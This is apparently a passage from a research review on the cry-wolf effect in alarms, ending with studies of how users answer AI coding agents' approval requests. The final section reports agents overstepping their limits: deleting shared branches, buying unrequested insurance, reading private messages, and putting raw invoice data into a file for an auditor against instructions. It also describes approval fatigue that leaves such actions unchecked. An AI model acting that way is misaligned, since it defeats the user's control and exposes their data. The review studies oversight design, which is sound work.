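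In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk built alarms of this kind for the chemical plant. Their detector had a d′ of 1.7, and 30 of every 100 containers were faulty. The lowest threshold was at about −0.15, just below the average reading for a good container. At that setting the detector gives an alert for 29 of the 30 faulty containers, but also for 39 of the 70 good ones, so the PPV is 43%.

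Now add two more thresholds, at about 1.0 and 1.85. The system gives a yellow alert for readings between the first and second thresholds, an amber alert between the second and third, and a red alert above the third. To find the PPV of one level, count the faulty and good containers whose readings fall between its lower threshold a and its upper threshold b:

PPV of the level = p[Φ(b − d′) − Φ(a − d′)] / (p[Φ(b − d′) − Φ(a − d′)] + (1 − p)[Φ(b) − Φ(a)])

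This is the earlier PPV formula, applied to a slice of each bell curve instead of everything above the cut. It gives about 18% for yellow and 50% for amber. For red, which has no upper threshold, the experiment's figure was 88%. The same 68 alerts still include 29 true ones: about 6 yellow, 9 amber and 14 red. People can now tell the detector's strong evidence from its weak evidence, although the detector is no better at finding faults.

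Alert levels might also protect trust. A false red light looks like an error, but a yellow light indicates only a possible fault, so people may not count it against the system when they find nothing wrong.

### What people do with the lower levels

Wiczorek and colleagues tested this in 2014 with 44 students, who also had an ordering task and couldn't check any of the alerts. One group had only red alerts, another had yellow and red, and the third had yellow, amber and red. The first three columns of numbers come from the experiment. The last two follow from them because students couldn't tell true alerts from false ones within a level.

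| Alert | Number | PPV | Answered | True alerts ignored | False alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single level** | | | | | |
| Red | 68 | 43% | 38 | 13 | 22 |
| **Two levels** | | | | | |
| Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Red | 16 | 88% | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| **Three levels** | | | | | |
| Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Red | 16 | 88% | 16 | 0 | 2 |

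Students made fewer wrong decisions with two levels than with one, and fewest with three, mainly because they answered fewer false alerts. Misses, which are usually the more dangerous error, did not fall significantly.

Students with three levels answered only one yellow alert in 34. Those alerts included about six of the 30 faulty containers, so almost nobody acted on faults the detector had found. Because a miss and a false alarm carried equal penalties, ignoring a yellow alert was the right choice. By the rule for answering an alert that nobody can check, it would become the wrong choice if the penalty for a miss were more than about 4.6 times the penalty for a false alarm. If a designer adds a low level to catch rare disasters, people may therefore ignore it.

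People respond differently when they can check an alert. Wiczorek and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which Wiczorek and Manzey compared a single alert with a two-level one at the same plant. Without a check button, students answered about 70% of the single alerts. With two levels, they answered 99% of the red alerts but only 31% of the yellow ones. Other students could check, and they checked 92% of the single alerts. With two levels, they could tell where a check was most useful, so they checked 92% of the yellow alerts but only 37% of the red ones. They answered the other red alerts directly.

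Students with two alert levels also sent more orders in that experiment, whether or not they could check the alerts. The 2014 comparison found no such gain. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that students in the later experiment answered only 55% of the single alerts, so having two levels could save them less time.

Other experiments give mixed results. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, concluded that people with likelihood information may answer fewer alarms overall but are more likely to answer the true ones. The effect was clearest when workload was high. In the cockpit experiments, Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from a three-level alert over a two-level one, but their levels reflected how close two planes would come, which is not quite the same as how likely the alert was to be true.

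### When extra levels make things worse

Zhou (*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, 2026) looked at whether the best form of alert depends on how reliable the system is. Eighteen graduate students searched X-ray images of subway passengers' bags, 30% of which contained a forbidden item. The system was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of cases, with six students at each level. Each student used both a two-message alert ("Danger" or "Safe") and a four-message alert that added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases.

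The two forms differed significantly only at 90% reliability, where students did better with the simpler alert. Their average d′ was about 2.8 with two messages and 1.87 with four, which was below the 2.56 that the system achieved by itself. Zhou suggests that the extra messages add little when the system is nearly always right, and may confuse or stress people.

Confusion over the uncertain messages can't fully explain the result, because at 90% reliability only about 16 images in 100 carried one. Students who followed every "Danger" and "Safe" message and guessed on the rest would have reached a d′ of about 2.4, so the group must also have made mistakes on images with a "Danger" or "Safe" message. Seeing the system's uncertainty on some images may have made them less willing to follow it in general, but with six people in the group, one or two poor searchers could also have lowered the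 average.

Zhou recommends four messages for less reliable systems and two for reliable ones. There is some support for using two messages with reliable systems, but the case for four rests mostly on interviews, in which students who used a 70% reliable system said they wanted more information. Those students did not perform significantly differently with four messages than with two.

### Levels or a higher threshold?

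Students with yellow, amber and red alerts mostly answered amber and red and ignored yellow, in effect turning three levels into one alert with a higher threshold. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk wondered whether this, rather than the extra information, explained the improvement. They later tested the idea with 59 students by adding a fourth system with a single alert at the middle threshold and a PPV of 69%.

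People with the single alert at the higher threshold did best. They answered nearly every alarm, left nearly every green light alone, and missed fewer faults than any other group. The detector missed about seven of the 30 faults at this setting, compared with one at the lowest threshold, but people who got alerts at the lowest threshold ignored so many that they missed more faults in the end. Compared with the single low-threshold alert, the three-level alert also improved people's ability to tell faulty containers from good ones, while the two-level alert did not improve it significantly. Ten of the 14 students with three levels ignored nearly all the yellow alerts.

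The three researchers nevertheless doubt that designers in most fields would choose the higher threshold, because people could hold them responsible for any event their system missed. They consider the three-level alert a reasonable compromise.

The higher threshold also worked because 30% of the containers were faulty. If only 1% were, the same detector could still reach a PPV of 69%, but only with a threshold so high that it caught just 2% or so of the faults. When faults are that rare and the detector is no better, most of the true alerts have to come at a level where nearly all alerts are false.

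## Whether the cry-wolf effect appears outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, controllers, drivers and families get many false alerts. If they behaved like the students who earned points in the chemical plant experiment, they would leave many true warnings unanswered. Researchers have looked for this effect in several fields, and one of the most direct studies did not find it.

### Air traffic controllers

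A conflict alert warns an air traffic controller that a computer predicts two planes will come closer together than the rules allow. Some people had partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for several collisions between aircraft, so *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts at five American facilities that handle traffic between airports.

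The researchers used radar tracks, which record where each plane flew before and after an alert, to judge whether the alert was true, whether a plane changed its path in response, how long that took, and whether the planes ended up too close together. If false alerts cause a cry-wolf effect, controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts should leave more true alerts unanswered, or answer them later.

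They did neither. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. The journal version, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), covers 495 alerts, of which 45% were false, and gives a range from 28% to 58%. The share of true alerts (PPV) therefore ran from 42% to 72%. Over much of this range, the chemical plant students went from ignoring many alarms to answering nearly all of them. The facilities with more false alerts did have more unanswered alerts, but there was no evidence that the extra unanswered alerts were true. Controllers had often changed a plane's path before the alert sounded.

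This is good evidence against a large cry-wolf effect among controllers, but it can't rule out a small one. The journal sample contained only about 270 true alerts, or 54 per facility. If controllers missed one true alert in 1,000, which would matter a lot in aviation, a sample of that size would contain no missed alerts about three times out of four. Every facility also had many false alerts, so the comparison doesn't show how controllers would behave if they had hardly any.

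Radar tracks also show only what the planes did. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a report for the Federal Aviation Administration, matched recordings of what controllers said to 607 conflict alerts and 178 warnings about planes flying too low. Of the 394 aircraft that received a response to a conflict, 91% got information about the other plane, but fewer than a third were told to change course, height or speed. A pilot who hears where the other plane is may keep flying straight on, and the radar track would then show no sign that the controller had responded.

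Controllers said nothing relevant about most of the conflict alerts between airports and nearly half of those near airports. None of these alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller letting planes get too close. Allendoerfer and colleagues list several reasons other than neglect for saying nothing. About half of the planes in conflict alerts between airports had a special status, such as military aircraft in airspace set aside for them, and the controller had agreed the plan for many of these flights beforehand. In other cases, the pilot was already talking to a different controller, or the controller had looked at the situation and decided that no action was needed. Controllers might also have missed some alerts, but the recordings don't show which ones.

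Response times are just as hard to interpret. Of the aircraft that got a response to a conflict, two thirds got it before the alert. When the first response was an instruction given after the alert, the median delay was 88 seconds. Controllers were probably watching to see whether the conflict would resolve itself, since changing a plane's route adds work and can create new conflicts, but in a laboratory the same delay would look like a severe cry-wolf effect. In the three cases where the first response was an instruction that clearly addressed the conflict directly, the median delay was four seconds.

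The two groups of researchers drew nearly opposite conclusions. Wickens and colleagues saw no need for substantial changes to the alert algorithms, except perhaps to help with conflicts that are hard to visualize. Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted the FAA to make reducing unnecessary alerts a top priority. They estimated that up to 87% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route between airports were of no use, counting both the alerts that got no response and those that came after the controller had already acted. They warned that these alerts would desensitize controllers, but acknowledged that their own data did not show this and relied on research from other fields. Unnecessary alerts may still be worth removing because they interrupt controllers, even if controllers keep responding to the true ones.

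Some systems do far worse than the American one. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 11 months of conflict alerts in the upper airspace of part of West Africa. Experts judged 313 of the 315 alerts to be false. Controllers had little need of the faulty alert because they had other, accurate tools, including one that compares flight plans to find conflicts early. The paper warns of a possible cry-wolf effect if the false alerts sound the same as other alarms, because controllers might start to disregard those too. There were too few true alerts to measure how well controllers responded to them.

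### Drivers at level crossings

At railway crossings, flashing lights and a falling gate signal drivers to stop. Faulty equipment can lower the gate when no train is coming. Gil, Multer and Yeh (2009) ran two experiments on this problem for the US Federal Railroad Administration, reported in *Effects of Active Warning Reliability on Motorist Compliance at Highway-Railroad Grade Crossings*.

In the first, eight people looked at pictures of crossings with the gate down, chose to stop or proceed, and were told after each choice whether it was correct. Each person saw 300 pictures at each of eight PPV levels, from 23% to 97%. When a train was coming, they stopped 33% of the time at the lowest PPV, 56% at a PPV of 40%, 79% at 60% and 98% at 97%. As in Bliss's experiment, people roughly matched their responses to the PPV but stopped somewhat more often than an exact match would require.

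Gil and colleagues also report that people could tell true warnings from false ones once the PPV reached 97%. This is probably an artefact, because nothing in the pictures distinguished the two. At that level there were only ten false warnings, and the report lists all eight people as stopping at exactly 90% of them. Most likely, everyone stopped at all ten and the researchers then applied a common correction that replaces perfect scores with slightly lower ones. The correction is larger for ten false warnings than for 290 true ones, so it creates a difference where there was none.

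The second experiment is closer to real driving. Twenty-five people drove a simulated car over 24 crossings three times, with a PPV of 40%, 60% or 83%. The warning system also sometimes missed a train. Beforehand, a task with pictures gave the drivers an idea of how reliable the warnings would be. The table shows how often the drivers broke the rules when the gate was down.

| | PPV 40% | PPV 60% | PPV 83% |
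|---|---|---|---|
| **Train coming** | | | |
| Broke the rules in any way | 74% | 71% | 71% |
| Went round the gate before the train | 37% | 29% | 36% |
| Went after the train, before the gate was up | 38% | 42% | 34% |
| **No train coming** | | | |
| Broke the rules in any way | 91% | 80% | 66% |
| Went round the gate without stopping | 73% | 58% | 48% |

Gil and colleagues conclude that unreliable warnings lead to more violations, but this is true only of the false warnings. When a train was coming, drivers broke the rules about equally often at every PPV. Drivers in the 40% condition had six false warnings before their first true one, yet they were no more likely to cut in front of the train than drivers in the 83% condition.

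The likely reason is that drivers could look and listen for the train. False alarms seem to have made them more willing to trust their own eyes over the gate, which changed what they did mainly when the track was clear. But drivers who crossed ahead of a train did so carelessly, on average about four seconds before it arrived. Three collisions with trains occurred over the whole experiment, at least one of them after the system failed to give a warning.

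The violation rates are weak evidence of how people drive on real roads. The drivers worked at the government transport research centre that ran the experiment, and they could win gift certificates of up to $75 for finishing quickly. A crash delayed them about ten seconds, while a train blocked the crossing for 15, so they could lose less time by hitting the train than by waiting for it. The comparison between PPVs is more useful than the rates, but people whose lives were at stake might respond to the PPV differently.

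Gil and colleagues also describe observations of real crossings. In Ontario in 1987, Wilde, Hay and Brites filmed drivers at five crossings with lights or gates. Only one crossing gave false alarms, which made up half of its activations, and drivers there broke the rules unusually often. That fits the cry-wolf effect, but because only one crossing was faulty, something else unusual about it could be the cause. Drivers also disobey warnings that are true. At another crossing, 67% of the drivers observed crossed in front of an approaching train when there were only flashing lights, and 38% still did so after the railway installed gates. Impatience and long waits presumably explain much of this, so a high violation rate does not by itself show that drivers have stopped believing the warning.

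### Tornado warnings

The share of American tornado warnings that are false varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009) used this variation in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* and found that tornadoes hurt more people where more of the recent warnings had been false. The difference remained after they accounted for how strong and frequent the tornadoes were and how much notice people had. According to Trainor and colleagues, an earlier analysis by the same pair put the increase in deaths and injuries at 29% to 40%.

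Casualties are the outcome that matters most, and counting them doesn't rely on people's memories, but the counts don show what people did when the warning came. People in places with many false alarms may not have taken shelter, or those places may differ in some other way that makes tornadoes deadlier, such as housing or terrain that the analysis did not fully capture. To find out whether false alarms change behaviour, researchers have to ask people what they did.

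Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone within about a month of 17 weather events, most of them real tornadoes. People were less likely to have taken protective action in counties with higher false alarm ratios, which is consistent with the cry-wolf effect. But the ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. If false alarms made people sceptical, one would expect people to think they were more common where the ratio was high.

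This may be because people respond to a history of false alarms without being able to quantify it, or because the ratio reflects some other difference between the counties. The survey covered only 17 counties, as different as the Bronx and rural Oklahoma, so the 804 interviews include at most 17 different ratios. The low response rate of 11% adds to the uncertainty.

Lim and colleagues got a different result from four online surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action, and it was unrelated to the ratio they perceived. On average, respondents thought 39% of warnings in their area were false, when the real figure for their counties was about 87%.

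People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report taking action. This contradicts a 2017 study by Jauernic and van den Broeke, which linked a higher perceived false alarm ratio to less sheltering. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take shelter more often, in which case the perceived ratio partly measures interest in the weather.

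The finding about actual ratios is weaker than the size of the surveys suggests. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false, and most of the others lived in counties where the great majority had been. The surveys could therefore hardly compare people who had experienced many false alarms with people who had experienced few. Respondents were also recalling a tornado that, for some, may have happened years earlier. Trainor and colleagues' respondents had fresher memories, but Lim and colleagues surveyed more people in more counties, so neither survey settles the question.

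Lim and colleagues also asked people how they feel when a tornado they were warned about does not come. Compared with how they felt during the warning, relief and gratitude rose sharply, fear and anxiety fell, and anger did not change. Embarrassment, which one would expect from Breznitz's account, rose by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. When asked how false alarms would affect their future behaviour, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess them. These answers are people's predictions about their own behaviour, and it is easy to give a flattering one.

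Forecasters have acted as though the effect were real. Lim and colleagues note that both the false alarm ratio and the share of tornadoes detected in advance have fallen since 2012. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* attributes this to a higher threshold for issuing warnings, with no change in forecasting skill. Signal detection theory predicts that raising the threshold without improving the detector will reduce both false alarms and detections. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit despite the extra misses. His argument depends on the casualty analysis being right about why more people die where false alarms are common.

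### What accidents show

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station and killed nine people. A track circuit, the electrical equipment that detects trains on a stretch of line, had failed to register the stopped train, so the automatic controls did not slow the one behind it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the circuit had been malfunctioning for days. The control centre's computer had raised alarms about it, but track-circuit alarms were so frequent that staff had come to treat them as routine.

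The collision shows that a true alarm can go unanswered among many others, with terrible results. It doesn't show how often this happens, because investigators study the alarm that preceded the crash and not the thousands of times when staff handled alarms well or ignored them without harm. It also doesn't show that staff would have acted on the alarm if there had been fewer. The failure may not be a cry-wolf effect in the strict sense, because some of the routine alarms probably reported real but brief faults, and staff may have had too many to follow up.

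Air traffic control has a similar record. Allendoerfer and colleagues began their work after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in 2006. The NTSB had also identified 11 accidents, investigated between 2002 and 2006, in which controllers either did not notice an alert or did not act properly on it. In the FAA's sample of 2,053 alerts of both kinds, none led to an operational error. Both findings can be true because, even if controllers respond well to nearly every alert that matters, the few failures across a whole country over several years can add up to 11 accidents.

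An earlier accident investigation found that somebody at an air traffic facility had muffled the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. Counting responses to warnings would not reveal this. Staff who muffle an alarm may still believe it and only want it to be quieter, but muffling makes the next true warning easier to miss.

### Why the field results differ from the laboratory results

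The most important difference is probably that controllers and drivers have information besides the alerts, while the students who ignored most of their alarms did not. A controller watches the planes on the radar and often knows about a conflict before the computer detects it. False alerts then do little damage, because the controller responds more to the traffic than to the alert. The in-car warnings in Song and Wolfe's experiment may be another example, since drivers who could see the road seem to have disregarded them.

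This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an alert is most valuable when the person has not seen the danger, and field studies contain few such cases. Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict was hard to visualize, controllers relied more on the alerting system but complied with it less. Controllers may therefore be least responsive to alerts when they most need them, though the study found this by comparing kinds of conflict, not facilities with more or fewer false alerts.

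Expertise might also protect people from the cry-wolf effect. Controllers train for years, and FAA rules require them to evaluate every conflict alert without delay. But experts in other fields leave alarms unanswered. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite a study in which anaesthetists responded to only 3.4% of operating-room alarms, and interviews in which hospital staff said they no longer responded to every alarm and sometimes missed critical ones. Many of the unanswered alarms probably needed no response, as with the controllers. The interviews are stronger evidence that training alone doesn't prevent the problem, although staff blamed the number of alarms and not only the false ones.

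The gap between actual and perceived false alarms matters more for tornado warnings than in laboratory experiments. People in experiments see dozens of alerts in an hour, and the experimenters often tell them which were false or what the PPV is. The average respondent in the surveys by Lim and colleagues lived in a county that had received about 13 tornado warnings in five years, and nobody announces afterwards that a warning was false. People who think 39% of warnings are false will not behave as though 87% were. This would explain why Lim and colleagues found no effect of the actual false alarm ratio, but it makes the opposite finding by Trainor and colleagues harder to understand.

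People also don't count every official false alarm as one. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% described an event that did not turn out as predicted, often adding that there had been a reason to warn. Another 35% said it was a warning given without good cause. For someone in the second group, a warning followed by a violent storm but no tornado is not a false alarm. Controllers can likewise often see why the computer predicted a collision, whereas people in a laboratory can see no reason for a red light on a good container.

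Finally, ignoring a true alert usually does far more harm outside the laboratory. At the chemical plant, missing a true alert and responding to a false one were equally bad. At the facility with the most false conflict alerts, 42% were true, so by the earlier rule for alerts that nobody can check, a controller should respond if a miss is more than 1.4 times as bad as a wasted response. A mid-air collision is far worse than that. For a tornado warning with a 13% chance of being true, a miss must be about seven times as bad. The threshold is much higher for a single household, because a tornado that makes the warning officially true may still pass miles from the house, but a death is also vastly worse than half an hour in the basement.

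On this account, the laboratory and field results conflict less than they seem to. Students ignored alarms when they benefited from doing so, while controllers kept responding to true alerts when failing to respond could kill people. By the same reasoning, a cry-wolf effect should appear in the field wherever people can do without the alert, and there is some evidence that it does. Gil and colleagues describe trials on real roads of in-car displays that told drivers about level crossings and trains. The drivers could also look for themselves and use the warnings at the crossing. Once they decided that the displays were unreliable, they stopped using them and did not regain trust in them.

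## How people respond to approval requests from AI agents

Users who are fed up with an AI agent's approval requests have to approve them unread or turn them off, whereas drivers who gave up on unreliable in-car displays could stop looking at them. In 2026 several research groups studied how often users do either, mostly with agents that write software.

### A request for every command

A coding agent works in a loop. A language model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command on the user's computer. A program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. A long task can take hundreds of steps.

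Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, normally paused before each command or file change and asked the user to allow or refuse it. Reading and searching files needed no permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example of a mistake that such requests should catch. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete them from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

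Most commands are harmless. They run tests, list files or install a package the project already uses, but the agent asks for approval of many of them anyway. It asks because of the kind of action, without evidence that this particular one is harmful, like a smoke detector that sounds whenever somebody turns on the stove. In signal detection terms, the alert threshold is so low that nearly every command passes it. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are then both close to 100%, and the share of requests that concern real trouble (the PPV) is about the same as the base rate. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, about one request in 1,000 is too.

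People also disagree about which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by hand and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Any count of good and bad approvals therefore depends partly on who labels the actions.

### What a high approval rate means

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. The company accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but it takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex.

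To measure how carefully users review requests, a researcher has to know which requests were harmful and how users responded to them. The approval rate alone is not enough. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful. A user who studies every request and refuses only the harmful ones approves 99%, while a user who never reads them approves 100%. Real users refuse 3%, which would be more than enough to stop every harmful action in this example. But they could also be approving all the harmful actions and refusing others because they dislike the agent's approach.

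Anthropic contrasts the 97% approval rate with how users respond when the agent presents a plan for a task. Users reject 39% of plans, so they clearly don't accept everything the agent offers. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, and perhaps two in five plans do need changing. The gap between the 39% and 3% rejection rates may reflect how often there is something to object to, rather than how closely people look.

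Users' settings are better evidence that people want to get rid of the requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allow every command and another 43% whose rules are nearly as broad. Some of these rules allow any Python program, which could delete files as easily as run tests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with requests turned off. A narrow rule for a harmless command is sensible, but a rule that covers almost everything removes the true warnings along with the nuisance, as the paper and masking tape over the air traffic controllers' speaker did.

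### A trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out how people respond to harmful requests. The testers did coding work in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of an automated check on the same commands.

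Based on counts that Anthropic reports, the testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89%).

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A tester and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers refused only 5% of the commands that the check wrongly allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

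Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more earlier requests, they refused about 5%, while the check did equally well throughout. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the dangerous command this late. If the refusal rate never rose above 17%, the overall rate of 13.6% implies that at most about 300 testers did, so the 5% represents about 15 refusals or fewer.

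### Is this a cry-wolf effect?

A cry-wolf effect could explain the fall from 17% to 5% after dozens of harmless requests, but so could tiredness or habituation to a familiar dialog box. Anthropic did not vary the share of harmless requests. Presumably every request before the dangerous one was harmless, so the number of false alarms, the number of requests and the time spent working all rose together.

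The early and late figures may also come from different kinds of people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous request appeared. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

False alarms during the session also can't explain why testers refused so few dangerous commands at the start. They approved about 83% of them even when they had seen few requests. Some may not have been able to read the commands. Others may have seen no reason to care, since the projects weren't theirs and a test environment contains little worth protecting. Testers may also have brought the habit of clicking "allow" from their own work, in which case false alarms from before the session would be part of the explanation.

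A lack of skill doesn't easily explain the later fall, because people don't forget how to read a command within a session. Low stakes might explain some of it, if testers became more confident over time that nothing they approved would do harm.

A better trial would give every group the same number of requests before a final, dangerous one, but vary the share that were harmful from group to group. Testers would learn after each answer whether they had been right. If the groups with fewer harmful requests approved the final request more often, that would be a cry-wolf effect. Other groups would all get the same share of harmful requests, but some would answer 10 requests and others 60, to measure the effect of the number of requests. Some testers would also get a rest before the final request, to test for tiredness, or a new-looking dialog box, to test for habituation.

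The researchers could test whether skill mattered by showing testers the same command again afterwards and asking, without time pressure, whether it was safe. They could test whether stakes mattered by deducting money from some testers' pay for each harmful command they approved. If the rates in two groups were as far apart as 17% and 5%, about 105 testers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so this trial had enough testers for ten groups.

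Even if harmless requests make people pay less attention, the reason might not be the same as with sirens. A siren without a fire suggests that the detector is unreliable, whereas a harmless request is evidence in favour of the agent, because the action it proposed was fine. People may therefore stop reading requests because they trust the agent more, rather than because they trust its requests less. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." They then had 36 people do programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants often missed defects that gave no outward sign and remained confident, but they readily noticed faulty work when a test visibly failed. If trust in the agent is the cause, a visible mistake by the agent should make people start reading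 again.

### Rules written in advance

Users who get more approval requests than they can read might do better by deciding some things beforehand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Eleven were necessary for the assistant's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

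People in the first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model allowed eight necessary actions and asked the person about the other ten, including all seven that overreached. People in the third group first chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

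| | Asked about every action | Model reviewed first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of requests that overreached | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| All overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked overreaching actions least often. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which deferred the decision, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. The rules reduced the number of requests, but Yan found no reliable time saving after counting the time spent writing them.

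The 67% leaves out actions that a "never" rule had already blocked, and the people who wrote those rules were probably the most cautious. But this doesn't explain the whole difference, because 60% of all overreaching actions went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40% in the group that answered every request. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already been careful, though the experiment can't show why they approved more.

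Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome. Other approvals look more like lapses. In 56 cases, someone in the group with rules had said beforehand that the assistant should never take a particular action, but was still asked to approve it because their rule was "ask". They approved 24 of the 56 requests.

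Yan's experiment also offers a rough test for a cry-wolf effect. For one group, the model's review removed almost half of the requests and raised the share that overreached from 39% to 70%. If false alarms make people careless, this group should have refused more of the overreach than the group that answered every request, but it refused slightly less. This is only weak evidence against the effect, because nobody told participants which requests overreached, so they had little chance to learn how common overreach was. Watching the model handle other actions may also have made them trust the assistant more.

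People who answered every request in this experiment refused 60% of those that went beyond the task, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Participants in this experiment read short descriptions in plain language and had no other work to do, and about two in five requests went beyond the task. So people don't always approve everything an agent requests, but the two experiments differ so much that it is hard to say which differences mattered.

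### What the request shows

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval requests in commercial products show the command itself on a single line, and describes this as the case where people get the least information. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in setup.py run. To check the request properly, the user would have to open the file and read it.

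That example comes from Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents misusing files, for instance by deleting or overwriting them. In 105 of them, a problem with the user's review was one of the causes. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do. A few reports involved both.

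Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative requests drive users to allow everything. This fits the rule that a check is worth making only if the harm it can be expected to prevent outweighs the effort. When the danger is hard to see in a request, each check takes longer, so fewer are worth making. The reports can't show how common the problem is, though, because they include only cases that somebody considered bad enough to report. They also can't show whether the same users would have kept reading if the requests had been clearer.

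*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested clearer requests with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asked to send the auditor a file named report.csv. The recipient was correct and the file name looked ordinary, but the agent had copied raw invoice data into the file.

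Each volunteer used one of four screens and judged six harmful and six harmless requests. The most detailed screens showed the user's original instructions and what the agent had done so far. One listed these events in the order they happened, and another organized the same facts around the consequence, for example stating that an attachment came from raw invoice rows.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
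|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, instructions and log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

With more information, people refused more safe and unsafe requests alike, but they also became better at telling the two apart. Treating each group as a single detector gives a d′ of about 1.3 with the short description and about 1.8 with the screen organised by consequence. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising them by consequence lowered unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but with only 20 people per screen, the plausible range is from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

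Half of the requests in this experiment were harmful, a far higher share than in ordinary use. Suppose that only ten requests in 1,000 were harmful, and that people refused harmful and harmless requests at the same rates as they did with the best screen. They would stop about eight of the ten harmful actions, but they would also refuse about 140 harmless ones and spend more than nine hours deciding. Few people would keep doing this. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main risk when harmful requests are rare, and recommend that future studies vary how common they are.

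### What developers say they do

Software developers describe similar behaviour. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests kept looking alike.

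However, 76.6% of the developers said they look more closely at requests to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. They are in effect sorting requests into levels, as a likelihood alarm would do for them. This saves effort, but it fails when the danger isn't visible in the request, as with "python3 setup.py".

Other answers suggest less care. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 users, only three said they read requests carefully, and 13 said they use "Always Allow" just to make the request go away. Someone who clicks that button may not want the agent to have lasting permission. Salerno and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about repeated approvals, which may come from tiredness or a deadline. Software that learns a user's preferences from past clicks could therefore learn to allow things the user never thought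 about.

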